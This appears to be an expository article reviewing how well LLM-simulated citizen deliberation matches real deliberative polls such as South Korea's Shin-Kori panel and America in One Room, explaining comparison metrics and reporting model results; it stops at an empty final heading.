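# Validating simulated deliberators against real deliberative forums

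## Real forums, simulated forums and idealized reflection

In simulated deliberation, large language models play the members of a group discussing a public question. A researcher writes short descriptions of several citizens, tells the model to answer as each one, and lets the resulting agents argue in text. Surveys before and after the discussion show whether the agents' stated opinions changed. Some researchers hope these simulations can provide a quick and cheap preview of what real citizens would conclude after deliberating. Others have tested whether such previews can be trusted by running simulations on questions that real people had already deliberated about and comparing the results.

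Simulated deliberation also interests researchers who want to know what people would conclude under idealized reflection, that is, with far more time, information and ability than any actual group has. A model that closely matched real citizens over a weekend forum might seem promising for this purpose. How much evidence the match would provide depends on exactly what the comparison had established.

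### The deliberative poll

The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to address a weakness of ordinary polling. Most people know little about most policy questions, which is reasonable because one person's opinion has almost no effect on what a government does. An ordinary poll therefore records impressions of headlines. In a deliberative poll, organizers poll a random sample, give its members the means and opportunity to think, and poll them again. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have done this more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

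America in One Room, a September 2019 poll on five issues in the coming presidential election, went through the whole sequence. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, drew a sample of registered voters that matched the electorate in age, party, education, region and other respects. It then randomly split the sample into a treatment group, from which the participants would come, and a control group, which would only fill in questionnaires. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), 2,741 people in the treatment group and 1,101 in the control group answered the first survey. The organizers assembled 526 delegates from those in the treatment group who were willing to come and flew them to a resort in Dallas.

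The delegates received a briefing booklet, prepared and checked by policy experts from both parties, that set out the arguments for and against each proposal. Over two days they discussed the proposals in small groups, each with a trained moderator, and questioned panels of experts and presidential candidates in plenary sessions. Moderators in this format keep the conversation civil and fair, and are trained not to give their own opinions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) puts the ideal group size at 8 to 15 people and stresses that nobody asks participants to agree or to persuade one another. At the end, 523 of the 526 delegates in Dallas answered the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire, as did 844 members of the control group.

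The results are differences between two waves, or rounds of surveying the same panel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the delegates' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 4.98 to 3.42. This is a net change for the group, and a net change can be small even when many individuals moved in opposite directions.

The control group is needed because opinions also change without deliberation, especially during an election campaign. If the people who stayed at home had changed their views just as much, the change among the delegates could not be attributed to the weekend. In the American case, assignment to the groups was random, but only willing members of the treatment group travelled, so the delegates may have differed from the controls in their interest in politics. According to Participedia, both groups also received briefing materials beforehand. If so, the comparison measures the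 effect of the event in Dallas but not that of the reading.

Most deliberative polls are about this long, and many are smaller. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD survey of 289 forums up to October 2019, gives an average of 226 participants and 1.6 days for deliberative polls. Involve's *Deliberative polling* gives a range of about 100 to 600 participants. Since 2018, many have taken place by video on a Stanford platform that manages the speaking queue and prompts quiet members without a human moderator. More than 30,000 people had used it by 2025. Gelauff and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Finland in which opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person, online with a human moderator, or on the platform.

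Deliberation moves opinion much more in some forums than in others. In South Korea's first deliberative poll, in 2011, the share of participants who wanted to continue humanitarian aid to the North regardless of its nuclear programme rose from 43 to 78 percent. Six years later, another South Korean panel considered whether to finish the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among those who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0 percent before any information to 59.2 percent at the end.

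### The citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly also chooses its members by lottery, but they write a report together. They spend the first meetings learning from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and can ask for more witnesses if they find gaps in the evidence. They then weigh the options in facilitated sessions, draft recommendations and vote on them. The assembly sends its report to the government, often with a minority report for views that didn't win enough votes, and the government replies.

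A citizens' assembly takes far longer than a poll. Česnulaitytė reports that assemblies average 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings spread over 47 weeks. These averages come from only six cases, all in Canada and Ireland according to the chapter's table. Citizens' juries go through the same phases with about 34 people over four days.

A recent example is the Dutch climate assembly, the country's first national assembly since 2006. According to the Dutch government, 175 people first met on 18 January 2025 and spent seven weekends considering how the Netherlands could eat, use goods and travel in ways better for the climate. They drew up 23 recommendations and passed 13 of them in a vote at the sixth meeting, according to the *Impactanalyse advies Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (2025). Each of the 13 had more than 75 percent support, according to IO+'s *Citizens' Climate Assembly* (2025),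 and the proposals included a six-year warranty on electronics and a plan to halve food waste. The assembly delivered its advice on 1 December 2025. The cabinet had promised to answer within six months and did so on 29 May 2026 (Dutch government, *Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat*, 2026).

Deliberative polls and assemblies provide different material for checking a simulation. A deliberative poll asks the same people the same question at two or more times, and a simulation can produce numbers in the same form. An assembly mainly produces written recommendations, which its members draft and vote on. A simulated assembly would write different recommendations, so someone would have to judge whether "a longer warranty" in one list is the same conclusion as "a right to repair" in the other.

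### Building a forum out of prompts

Cost is one reason to simulate. Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*, another chapter of the OECD survey, puts the average cost of an assembly at about 1.8 million euros. A second reason is that nobody can run a real forum twice. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, point out that organizers see the outcome only when the process is over, too late to try a different way of recruiting members or ordering the speakers. They propose testing such changes on a computer model of the deliberating community, but say the model is not meant to replace the community.

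Jang and colleagues, at two South Korean universities, built a simulated forum of the now common kind and published their prompts. To replay the Shin-Kori poll, they took 498 records from the real panel's first survey, sampled to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. They turned each record into a one-line persona giving age, sex, province, occupation and party, and gave the model a standing instruction that it is a South Korean citizen with this profile. In the basic version, the persona omits the respondent's own answer about the reactors, so the model has to infer it from the rest. For other experiments they used much richer personas, 640 invented Koreans who each had a written background story.

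Before any discussion, each agent answers a private survey. The prompt gives two positions, resume or halt, and the agent must copy out the one it is closer to. The positions appear in random order and without labels such as A and B, because earlier research had found that language models favour some options merely because of their order or label. The agents then receive briefing materials, a summary of about 340 Korean characters for each side, which stay in every later prompt. They then take the survey again.

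The software then divides the agents into 83 rooms of six. In each round, every agent speaks once, in random order. The agent's prompt contains the persona, the issue, the summaries and the complete transcript so far, followed by a request to continue the discussion and state a view in two to four sentences. The software appends each reply to the transcript for the next agent to read. After each of the three rounds, all six agents answer the private survey again, this time with access to the transcript. Their answers are not added to the transcript, so no agent sees how another answered.

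An agent of this kind has no memory apart from the text in its prompt. When it "changes its mind", the same model has received a longer prompt and returned the other option. Another agent's argument in the added text may have caused the change, but so may the agent's own earlier speeches or simply being asked again.

The replay is also much shorter than the formats it imitates. A person could read its eighteen turns, each at most four sentences long, in a few minutes.

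| | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly | Simulated forum (Jang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 226 on average | 90 on average | 498 agents in rooms of six |
| Length | 1.6 days | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | three rounds, 18 turns per room |
| Information | briefing booklet, questions to experts | witnesses, submissions, further evidence on request | two short summaries |
| Guidance | neutral moderators | trained facilitators | none |
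| Result | survey answers before and after | recommendations and a vote | survey answers before and after each round |

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion stage is thinner than the real three-day session, which had expert presentations, question time and moderators. It also lacks the informal contact of a real forum. Gelauff and colleagues, who argue for online forums, concede that their platform has not reproduced the camaraderie of coffee breaks and shared meals.

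Some simulations leave out discussion. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, made 526 personas, each with 13 attributes, from the delegates of America in One Room and asked them 72 of the poll's questions with and without a balanced briefing. In the main design, the personas do not interact and the model does not see its earlier answer, so the "change" is the difference between two separate queries. The human delegates read a booklet and also spent two days in conversation, so the comparison is less even than the paper's phrase "identical interventions" suggests.

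### Idealized reflection

Idealized reflection is thinking under much better conditions than anyone actually has, with as much time as the question needs, all the relevant information, the ability to follow every argument, and none of the usual distortions, such as fatigue, fear, or deference to whoever speaks most confidently. A person's idealized judgment is what they would conclude after such reflection, and the concept also applies to a group or to everyone. Because these conditions never occur, no survey can record an idealized judgment. Philosophers disagree about which improvements to include and how much authority the resulting judgment would have.

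A deliberative poll is a small step toward idealized reflection. Stanford University presents participants' changes of opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become better informed and more engaged. This is also a claim about a hypothetical situation, since most of the public never receives the briefing booklet or attends the weekend of discussion. The step is small because the participants are still busy people with ordinary powers of concentration, and they deliberate for only a weekend.

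Some people want to simulate idealized reflection because they see no other way to reach it. A real group cannot deliberate for centuries, and it can only guess at options that do not exist yet, such as institutions nobody has designed or technologies nobody has built. A researcher can run simulated deliberators for ten thousand rounds, then restart them with the arguments in a different order and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Simulation may also have a practical use in advanced AI. Under some proposals, a powerful system would be directed towards what people would want after ample reflection, rather than what they ask for now. Whoever built such a system would need to estimate what people would want, and simulated deliberation is one possible way to do so.

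### Three claims behind the word "validated"

In the most modest sense, a simulated forum is validated if it predicts what a real forum concludes, measured by either the participants' final opinions or how their opinions change. This is called outcome agreement. It requires a measure of agreement and a standard for how close the results must be, but the claim is an ordinary forecast that a real forum's results can prove wrong.

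Someone may instead mean process agreement, where the simulation's results have the same causes as the people's. If the delegates changed their views because an expert corrected a mistaken belief about costs, the agents should change theirs when they hear the correction and keep them when they don't. Outcome agreement does not guarantee this, because a model that had the panel's final report in its training data could return the right percentages without simulating anyone. This is a real risk in the Shin-Kori case. When Jang and colleagues asked six models directly what the panel had recommended, all six answered correctly. Agents might also respond to arguments just as people do but end with the wrong opinions because they started with the wrong ones. Jang and colleagues therefore treat the agents' starting opinions and their responsiveness to one another as separate requirements, each with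 its own test.

The most ambitious of the three claims is that the conclusions of a very long run deserve trust. Unlike the other two, it concerns conditions under which no one has observed real people, so a bias too slight to notice after three rounds might determine the result after three thousand. It also includes a value judgment. Even if a simulation perfectly forecasts what a group would end up believing, the group might be mistaken if long discussion wears down the members who were right.

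Different users need different claims to be true. A ministry that only wants to know how a panel will vote needs only outcome agreement. Novelli and colleagues need more, because they want to change a forum's rules and observe the effects, and a simulation that matches a known result by accident can't be relied on once the rules change. One test they suggest is to replay a past event and compare the predicted outcome with the actual one. By itself, that test would show only outcome agreement, which is not enough for their purpose. Anyone who wants to learn what humanity would think after centuries of reflection needs the claim about long runs, despite its difficulties.

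Researchers have so far examined outcome agreement by comparing simulated opinions with the survey waves of real polls, and process agreement by changing what agents can see to find out what influences them. There is no human record to compare with the conclusions of a very long simulation.

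## What it means for a simulation to agree with a forum

Whether a simulation shows outcome agreement depends on the measure. Suppose six people rate a proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), discuss it, and rate it again. A simulation starts from the same initial ratings. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Before | After the forum | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
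| A, under 40 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| B, under 40 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C, under 40 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| D, over 40 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| E, over 40 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| F, over 40 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, and the final ratings are the same six numbers, so a bar chart of the results would look identical. But in the simulation everyone moved up by one point, while in the forum A went from the strongest opponent to a supporter and D went from a supporter to an opponent.

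### The quantities to compare

The starting distribution comes first, because a simulation can end in the right place by accident. If a forum moves from 40 to 60 percent support and the agents move from 70 to 60, the final shares match although the opinions moved in opposite directions. To compare two distributions, let p(k) be the share of people who give answer k and q(k) the share of agents who do. The total variation distance is

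TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|,

summed over all the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It also has a plain meaning, as the smallest share of respondents who would have to switch answers to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0 both before and after the discussion.

Net change is Δ = ȳ(after) − ȳ(before), where ȳ is the average answer. For a question with two options, ȳ is instead the share choosing one of them. Both columns in the example give Δ = +1.

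Change by subgroup, Δ(g), applies the same formula within each group g. A researcher can then average the absolute difference between the human and simulated Δ(g) over all the groups. In the invented forum, people under 40 rose by 3 points and people over 40 fell by 1, while both groups of agents rose by 1. Subgroups can also be compared before any change takes place. Jang and colleagues calculate how far each group of agents is from its human counterpart in percentage points. Separately, they check whether the agents put the right group ahead wherever two human groups differ by more than five points, which agents can do even when every share is far off.

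The usual measure of spread is the variance, s² = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1), where yᵢ is person i's answer, ȳ is the mean answer and n is the number of people. The variance falls when the group converges and rises when its members disagree more. Here the variance is 5.6 throughout.

None of these figures measures how much individuals moved. Person i's movement is dᵢ = yᵢ(after) − yᵢ(before), and the average absolute movement is 2.3 points in the forum and 1.0 in the simulation. A stricter test compares each agent's dᵢ with that of the person it stands in for. This requires agents built from particular participants, and those participants' answers from both waves.

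Kendall's tau measures whether people kept their order. Take every possible pair of people, and count the pairs in which the same person has the higher rating both times (C) and the pairs that swap (D). With no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The six people form 15 pairs. Five pairs swap order in the forum, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. No pairs swap in the simulation, so τ = 1. τ also stays at 1 if everyone moves by the same amount or proportionally closer to the average.

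The reasons and recommendations that a forum produces have no equally natural measure. Coders can reduce the human and simulated texts to two lists of distinct points, then divide the number of points on both lists by the number on at least one. The result depends on the coders, who may disagree even on simpler judgments. In *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements from an online forum as supporting, opposing or neutral about the proposal under discussion. All four agreed on only 15. Matching differently worded recommendations is presumably harder.

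### Opinion mixing in the Meta Community Forums

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether real deliberation moves people in parallel, like the simulation in the table, or changes who agrees with whom. They call this reordering opinion mixing and measure it with tau. Their data come from two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 forum covered bullying and safety in virtual reality and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 71 opinion questions. The 2023 forum covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants in four countries and 44 questions. Each had a randomly assigned control group that answered both surveys but received no briefing and did not take part in discussion.

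| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Tau was lower among the deliberators than among the controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. The effect is very consistent but small. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, which is about 62 percent for the 2022 deliberators and 65 percent for the controls, so deliberation changed the order of two or three more pairs in every hundred. More than a third of pairs changed order even among the controls, who had discussed nothing and read nothing, because survey answers are noisy and people reconsider on their own.

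Goyal and colleagues attribute the extra reordering to participants reconsidering their positions. That is plausible, but careless answering would also lower tau. The control group rules out carelessness only if the deliberators filled in the second questionnaire as carefully after up to four sessions as the control group did after none.

Mean reversion, in the last row, is the correlation between a person's starting opinion and their movement, with the sign reversed. It is positive when people at the extremes tend to move inwards. Noise also makes it positive, since someone who gave an unusually high answer by chance will probably give a lower one next time. If everyone answered both surveys at random, it would be about 0.71, higher than any figure in the table.

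These results give a simulation two targets for each quantity. Agents who answer the survey twice without deliberating should resemble the controls, with a tau of about 0.3 or 0.4. Agents who deliberate should have a slightly lower tau. In the control condition, a model that repeats its answers exactly would have a tau of 1, and one that answers at random would have a tau near 0. Neither would resemble people, even if its averages were right.

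The variance results are harder to imitate. Opinions converged on nearly every question among the controls, but among the deliberators they converged on some questions and diverged on others. A simulation whose agents always moved closer together would have matched the direction of the change in variance on 43 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 40 of the 44 in 2023. It would score very well on the 2023 forum even though it could not tell which topics divide people.

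All of these measures leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. This matters little in the 2022 forum, where only 7.3 percent of the deliberators' first answers and 3.3 percent of their last were "no opinion". It would matter more in South Korea's poll on the Shin-Kori reactors, where more than a third of the panel began undecided.

### What happened in the Shin-Kori poll

President Moon Jae-in's government took office in 2017 intending to phase out nuclear power, but two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already under construction. The government suspended the work and asked a citizen panel what to do. According to Participedia, the organizers invited 500 people, of whom 478 came to an orientation on 16 September and 471 eventually voted. The members received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side had written its own chapter. Their final session ran from 13 to 15 October.

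The committee surveyed the panel four times. Jang and colleagues compare their agents with three of these surveys: the first, before members received any information; the third, after presentations and study materials; and the fourth, after the final session. Among members who took a side, the share who favored resuming construction was 57.0, 59.3 and 59.2 percent in these three surveys. The undecided share fell from 35.8 percent in the first to 3.3 percent in the fourth. Combining the two sets of figures gives shares of the whole panel.

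| | First wave | Fourth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume, among those taking a side | 57.0% | 59.2% | +2.2 |
| Resume, among everyone | about 37% | about 57% | about +20 |
| Halt, among everyone | about 28% | about 39% | about +12 |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% | −32.5 |

The top row suggests that deliberation had little effect, while the second row shows a 20-point rise in support for the reactors. Both are correct because the undecided members split between the sides in nearly the same proportion as the people who had already decided. Each side grew a great deal, but the ratio between them barely changed.

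Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided people before the three-day session and about 13 after it, and say that the undecided turned to resumption. But their counts, combined with the shares that Jang and colleagues report, imply a more even split, with resumption gaining about 70 people over the three days and halting gaining nearly 50.

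"The members were increasingly convinced the construction should be resumed," the committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, told reporters (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). In his official statement, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (김, 2017), he said the lead for resumption had widened with every survey. The lead did widen as a share of the whole panel, but among members with a side it was 18.6 points before the final session and 18.4 after it. Almost all the late growth therefore came from undecided members choosing a side. A simulation with no undecided option could not reproduce this, even if its final percentages were accurate.

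The fourth survey also asked members to choose a side, which produced the official result of 59.5 percent to 40.5. According to 김, support for resuming had risen in every age group, and most among people in their twenties and thirties. A simulation in which only older agents came to support resuming could produce the same net change but would be wrong about who changed.

On nuclear policy overall, 53.2 percent wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5 percent to maintain it and 9.7 percent to expand it. Since 59.5 percent wanted to finish these reactors, and 59.5 and 53.2 add up to 112.7, at least one member in eight must have wanted both to finish them and to reduce nuclear power overall. Simulated agents that treated the first question as a vote for or against nuclear energy might match the 59.5 percent even if none of them held both views.

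The panel's recommendations provide another test. When asked what should accompany a decision to resume, 33.0 percent of members chose stricter safety standards, 27.6 percent more investment in renewable energy and 25.3 percent a quick solution for spent fuel. Simulated agents could choose from the same list, and total variation distance could measure how far their distribution is from the panel's. But members could also write in their own suggestions, and comparing these with what agents write requires someone to read both. Seventy-four members wanted the government to root out corruption in the nuclear industry and manage it more openly, and 59 wanted measures to protect or compensate people living near the plants.

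Kim and colleagues also report that members who gave more weight to a stable and cheap electricity supply tended to favour resuming, while those who gave more weight to safety and the environment tended to favour halting. Only one of six considerations, the effect on regional and national industry, changed significantly in importance between the third and fourth waves. If that is right, most undecided members reached a decision without greatly changing what they cared about. The paper is a three-page conference contribution, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but a simulation would have to reproduce this sort of result to support a claim of process agreement.

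The published percentages are not enough to calculate tau or individual movement. Jang and colleagues say they could compare only distributions because the committee released individual records only for the first wave. But Kim and colleagues describe paired tests between the third and fourth waves, which normally require each member's answers from both. Some researchers may therefore have had the records needed for a person-by-person comparison.

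### The no-change baseline

The cheapest forecast of a forum is that its members will end where they began. A simulation is useful only if it does better. One common way to express this is a skill score,

skill = 1 − (error of the simulation) / (error of the baseline),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that is no better than assuming no change, and negative for one that is worse.

Among Shin-Kori panel members who took a side, the baseline forecast of no change from the first wave misses each side's fourth-wave share by 2.2 points, which leaves very little room for a simulation to improve on it. With the undecided included, the total variation distance between the first and fourth waves is 0.325, so the same forecast puts nearly a third of the panel in the wrong category. The baseline therefore looks much easier to beat when a researcher reports all three options than when they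 report only the two-sided share.

The baseline is less accurate where opinion changed more. It would have missed by 35 points on humanitarian aid to the North in South Korea's 2011 poll, and by about 1.6 points on the ten-point refugee question in America in One Room. Such questions can test whether a simulation predicts change. Those on which opinion held steady are also useful, but mostly for checking whether the simulation predicts change that didn't happen.

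For some quantities, "no change" is the wrong baseline because they shift even without deliberation. Among the 2022 Meta controls, variance fell on 69 of 71 questions, and the median tau was 0.296 instead of the 1 expected under no change. The better baseline for these quantities is the change seen when people retake the survey without deliberating.

### How closely could any prediction agree?

Even a perfect simulation would not match a real forum exactly, because a second forum on the same question would not match the first. The noise ceiling is the best agreement that this variation allows.

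Part of the variation comes from who happens to be on the panel. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 4.4 points either way when p = 0.595 and n = 471. The committee's official margin was smaller, at 3.6 points, because it took account of how opinion was distributed by sex and age. By the simpler figure, two separately drawn panels of this size could differ by up to about 6.3 points in 19 cases out of 20, even if deliberation affected everyone in the same way. A forecast equal to the exact average over many such panels would do somewhat better than a second panel, because only the real panel's result would be subject to chance, but it would still typically miss by about 2 points.

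The no-change baseline missed the two-sided share by 2.2 points, about as much as that ideal forecast would. One poll is therefore not enough to distinguish an excellent simulation from a forecast of no change on this statistic. A simulation has far more room to improve on the baseline in the three-option distribution, where the baseline's total variation distance is 0.325. Jang and colleagues calculate that two samples from the same distribution would be about 0.03 apart, roughly a tenth of that distance.

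Even an accurate simulation can be expected to match subgroups much less closely than the full forum, because subgroups are smaller. If a subgroup of 80 people splits evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a simulation that misses the subgroup's share by 8 points may still be accurate.

The calculation assumes that the alternative panel is a fresh draw. A simulation given the actual panel's first-wave answers has some information about what was peculiar to that draw, so it should match the forum more closely than a simulation built from census data. The no-change baseline has the same advantage.

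Results also vary between rooms, because people who talk together may end up more alike. Goyal and colleagues studied this in Shaping Our Future, a 2021 online forum with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Sixty rooms discussed three political reforms and 56 discussed five climate and economic proposals. A computer program assigned people to rooms at random and moderated every room in the same way. A language model then rated each of 6,232 statements as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Each half-point increase in the average rating of a room's statements went with final views about 0.8 points more favourable among its members on the ten-point scale, after adjusting for their initial views.

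The association was weaker but still clear among members who said nothing about the proposal. This makes it less likely that speakers were just announcing changes of mind they had already made, though this remains possible. Shifts were also larger when speakers backed their support with examples or anecdotes, but the novelty of what they said made no detectable difference.

Statisticians account for the effect of shared rooms by multiplying the variance of an estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in a room and ρ is the correlation between the final opinions of people who shared one. With ten people to a room and a correlation of only 0.05, the Shin-Kori margin would grow from 4.4 to 5.3 points. The room size and correlation are illustrative, since the published results do not give ρ for that panel. A forum with fifty rooms averages out most of the differences between them,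 but a citizens' jury of 34 people is far less able to do so.

Everyone in a forum reads the same briefing booklet. In the Shin-Kori sourcebook, the advocates of each side wrote their own case. If one team had written a better chapter, it could have shifted all 471 members in the same direction, and a larger panel or more rooms would not have cancelled the effect. The same applies to the experts who speak in plenary sessions, and to moderators if a few of them run many rooms.

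The most direct way to measure this variation is to hold several forums on the same question, each with its own panel, briefing and moderators, and compare the results. Such evidence is scarce, though the randomized trial of discussion formats in Finland comes close. The formats produced similar results, which suggests that format contributes little to the variation, but the trial does not show how a different booklet would have changed the results. The two Meta forums both produced opinion mixing, which supports it as a general pattern. Because they dealt with different subjects, they cannot show whether a second forum on the same question would reach the same answer.

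Jang and colleagues therefore had to estimate the uncertainty in the human result from sampling alone, by repeatedly redrawing a panel of 471. The true ceiling is probably lower than that calculation implies, but nobody knows by how much. A miss of 4 or 5 points on a single poll is weak evidence against a simulation. All six of their models missed the final Shin-Kori share by 10 to 29 points, which is too much to attribute to sampling chance.

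## Two tests against actual deliberative polls

Two studies from 2026 built agents from records of people surveyed in a real deliberative poll, then compared the agents' answers with the real ones. Jang and colleagues used South Korea's Shin-Kori poll, and Wali and Tayyab used America in One Room. Neither study found a model that matched the participants. The Korean result is better supported, partly because its agents at least held a discussion, and partly because some of the American failures turn out to be smaller or different in kind when the numbers are examined closely.

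### The Shin-Kori replay

Jang and colleagues ran 498 agents, in 83 rooms of six, on each of six models. The table gives the percentage who chose to resume construction, among those who took a side. "After information" refers to the panel's survey wave after the presentations and study materials, and to the agents' survey after the two short summaries. The last column is the skill score against a forecast that the panel would stay at its first-wave figure of 57.0 percent.

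| | Before information | After information | After discussion | Final error (points) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| No-change forecast | | | 57.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 15.0 | −5.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 14.2 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 10.1 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 28.6 | −12.0 |
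| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 22.3 | −9.1 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 16.2 | −6.4 |

Before the agents had read or heard anything, 29 percent of DeepSeek's supported resuming, compared with 89 percent of Qwen's, although both sets worked from the same kind of one-line description. That 60-point gap comes from the choice of model and is larger than the 35-point change that deliberation produced in South Korea's 2011 poll on aid to the North. Only Claude Haiku 5.5's agents started close enough to the panel that sampling chance could explain the difference.

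The agents did better at identifying which groups supported the reactors more. In the real first wave, support differed by more than five points between 21 pairs of groups defined by sex, age, region or party. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna ranked the right group higher in all 21 pairs, and the other four models did so in 17 or 18. But the estimates of how much each group supported the reactors were badly wrong. The average error was 10 points for GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku, 14 for GPT-6-luna, 16 for GPT-4.1-mini, 26 for DeepSeek and 32 for Qwen.

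The five attributes in each persona leave out most of what might lead someone to favour or oppose a reactor, which may explain the poor results, but richer personas did not help elsewhere in the study. Jang and colleagues also asked their 640 invented Koreans eight policy questions from two national surveys. GPT-6-sol missed the real survey shares by an average of 41 points with no persona, 30 points with four demographic attributes, and 31 points with a full life story. Across all six models, agents with life stories missed by 23 to 31 points.

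The invented Koreans were also too similar to one another. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 or 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people who shared those traits. Personas based on a real participant's own words, or their answers to other survey questions, might still do better, because an invented life story may contain very little information about anyone's opinions.

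Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, by 28 points for Qwen, while the panel's support rose by 2.3 points after its own reading and presentations. GPT-6-luna and Qwen were within sampling error of the panel at this stage, but only because their support had started much too high and then fallen.

Discussion then barely moved the panel, but it took another 18 points off GPT-6-luna and Qwen and added 10 to GPT-4.1-mini. The results were similar when agents could see only their own speeches. All six models ended with a majority for halting, of between 51 and 69 percent, whereas the real panel recommended finishing the reactors. A ministry that relied on the agreement among the six models would have predicted the wrong recommendation.

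The spread between the models narrowed from 60 points at the start to less than 19 at the end, but they did not converge on Korean opinion in 2017. The summaries may partly explain this. Jang and colleagues wrote them for the study and kept them within three characters of the same length, but that doesn't make them equally persuasive. The case for halting includes Fukushima, a recent earthquake and the 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres of the site. Much of the case for resuming concerns sunk costs, electricity prices and reserve margins. The real panel read cases that the two sides had written themselves. Giving the same summaries to a sample of real people would show how much of the fall comes from the text and how much from the models.

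### Against a forecast of no change

Every model predicts the final two-sided share far less accurately than the no-change forecast does. The skill scores look extreme partly because that forecast missed by only 2.2 points. But if that error were twice as large, at 4.4 points, the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, would still have a skill of −1.3.

A researcher could instead use the agents' first answers as the forecast, without simulating deliberation. Those answers would have been more accurate than the post-deliberation answers for three of the six models (GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku) and less accurate for the other three.

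Net change gives a very different ranking. Between the first and last waves, support for resuming rose by 2.2 points in the panel and by 1.9 points among DeepSeek's agents. DeepSeek nearly matches the panel on this measure, although its final share is the furthest from the panel's. The match is probably luck, because when Jang and colleagues ran the same model with a made-up name for the plant, its support rose by 16 points. Support in the other five models changed by between −46 and +6 points.

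Anyone choosing a model based on net change would have picked the one that forecast a majority of more than two to one against the reactors.

The simulations compare better with the panel when undecided people are counted. Jang and colleagues also ran the survey with "I reserve judgment" as a third option. At the start, the share of undecided agents ranged from 11 percent for GPT-6-sol to 67 percent for GPT-6-luna, compared with 35.8 percent of the panel. After discussion, it was between 0 and 9 percent for five models and 27 percent for Claude Haiku, compared with 3.3 percent of the panel. The total variation distance from the panel's final three-way split was 0.13 to 0.29 for the models and 0.325 for the no-change forecast, so every model beat the forecast on this measure.

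That is a weak achievement, because the no-change forecast leaves a third of the panel undecided after a month of study and a vote. A slightly less naive forecast would split the undecided between the two sides in the same proportions as everyone else, giving 57 percent for resuming and 43 percent for halting. Its distance from the real result is about 0.04, close to the best score anyone could expect, since two samples of the same population would be expected to differ by 0.03. The best simulation is more than three times as far from the real result as this simple calculation, which uses no language model. The calculation does have the advantage of hindsight, since undecided people in another poll might all go one way.

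### Giving the agents the real answers

Since the agents began with the wrong opinions, Jang and colleagues added a condition in which each agent's first speaking prompt also stated the side that the real respondent had chosen in the first wave. This brought every model closer to the panel. The final shares were 51.4 percent for GPT-6-sol, 52.8 for GPT-6-luna, 53.8 for GPT-4.1-mini, 43.2 for DeepSeek, 51.8 for Claude Haiku and 52.8 for Qwen. For GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini, the remaining difference is small enough that it could be due to sampling chance.

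Most of the improvement comes from agents copying the side named in the added line. That line contradicted the answer the agent had given after the summaries in 30 to 49 percent of cases, and 88 to 100 percent of those agents ended on the side it named. The condition therefore mostly reproduces the panel's first wave, as the no-change forecast does, but the forecast has a lower error, at 2.2 points against 5.4 for the best model.

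The remaining error seems to come from the people who were undecided in the first wave, because their agents received no extra line. If all the other agents kept to the side in their prompts, fewer than half of the undecided members' agents chose to resume in every model, and fewer than one in five did in DeepSeek's. The real undecided members favored resuming by about five to three. Their choices were the most important to predict, since everyone else's views were already on record.

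### Did the models remember the result?

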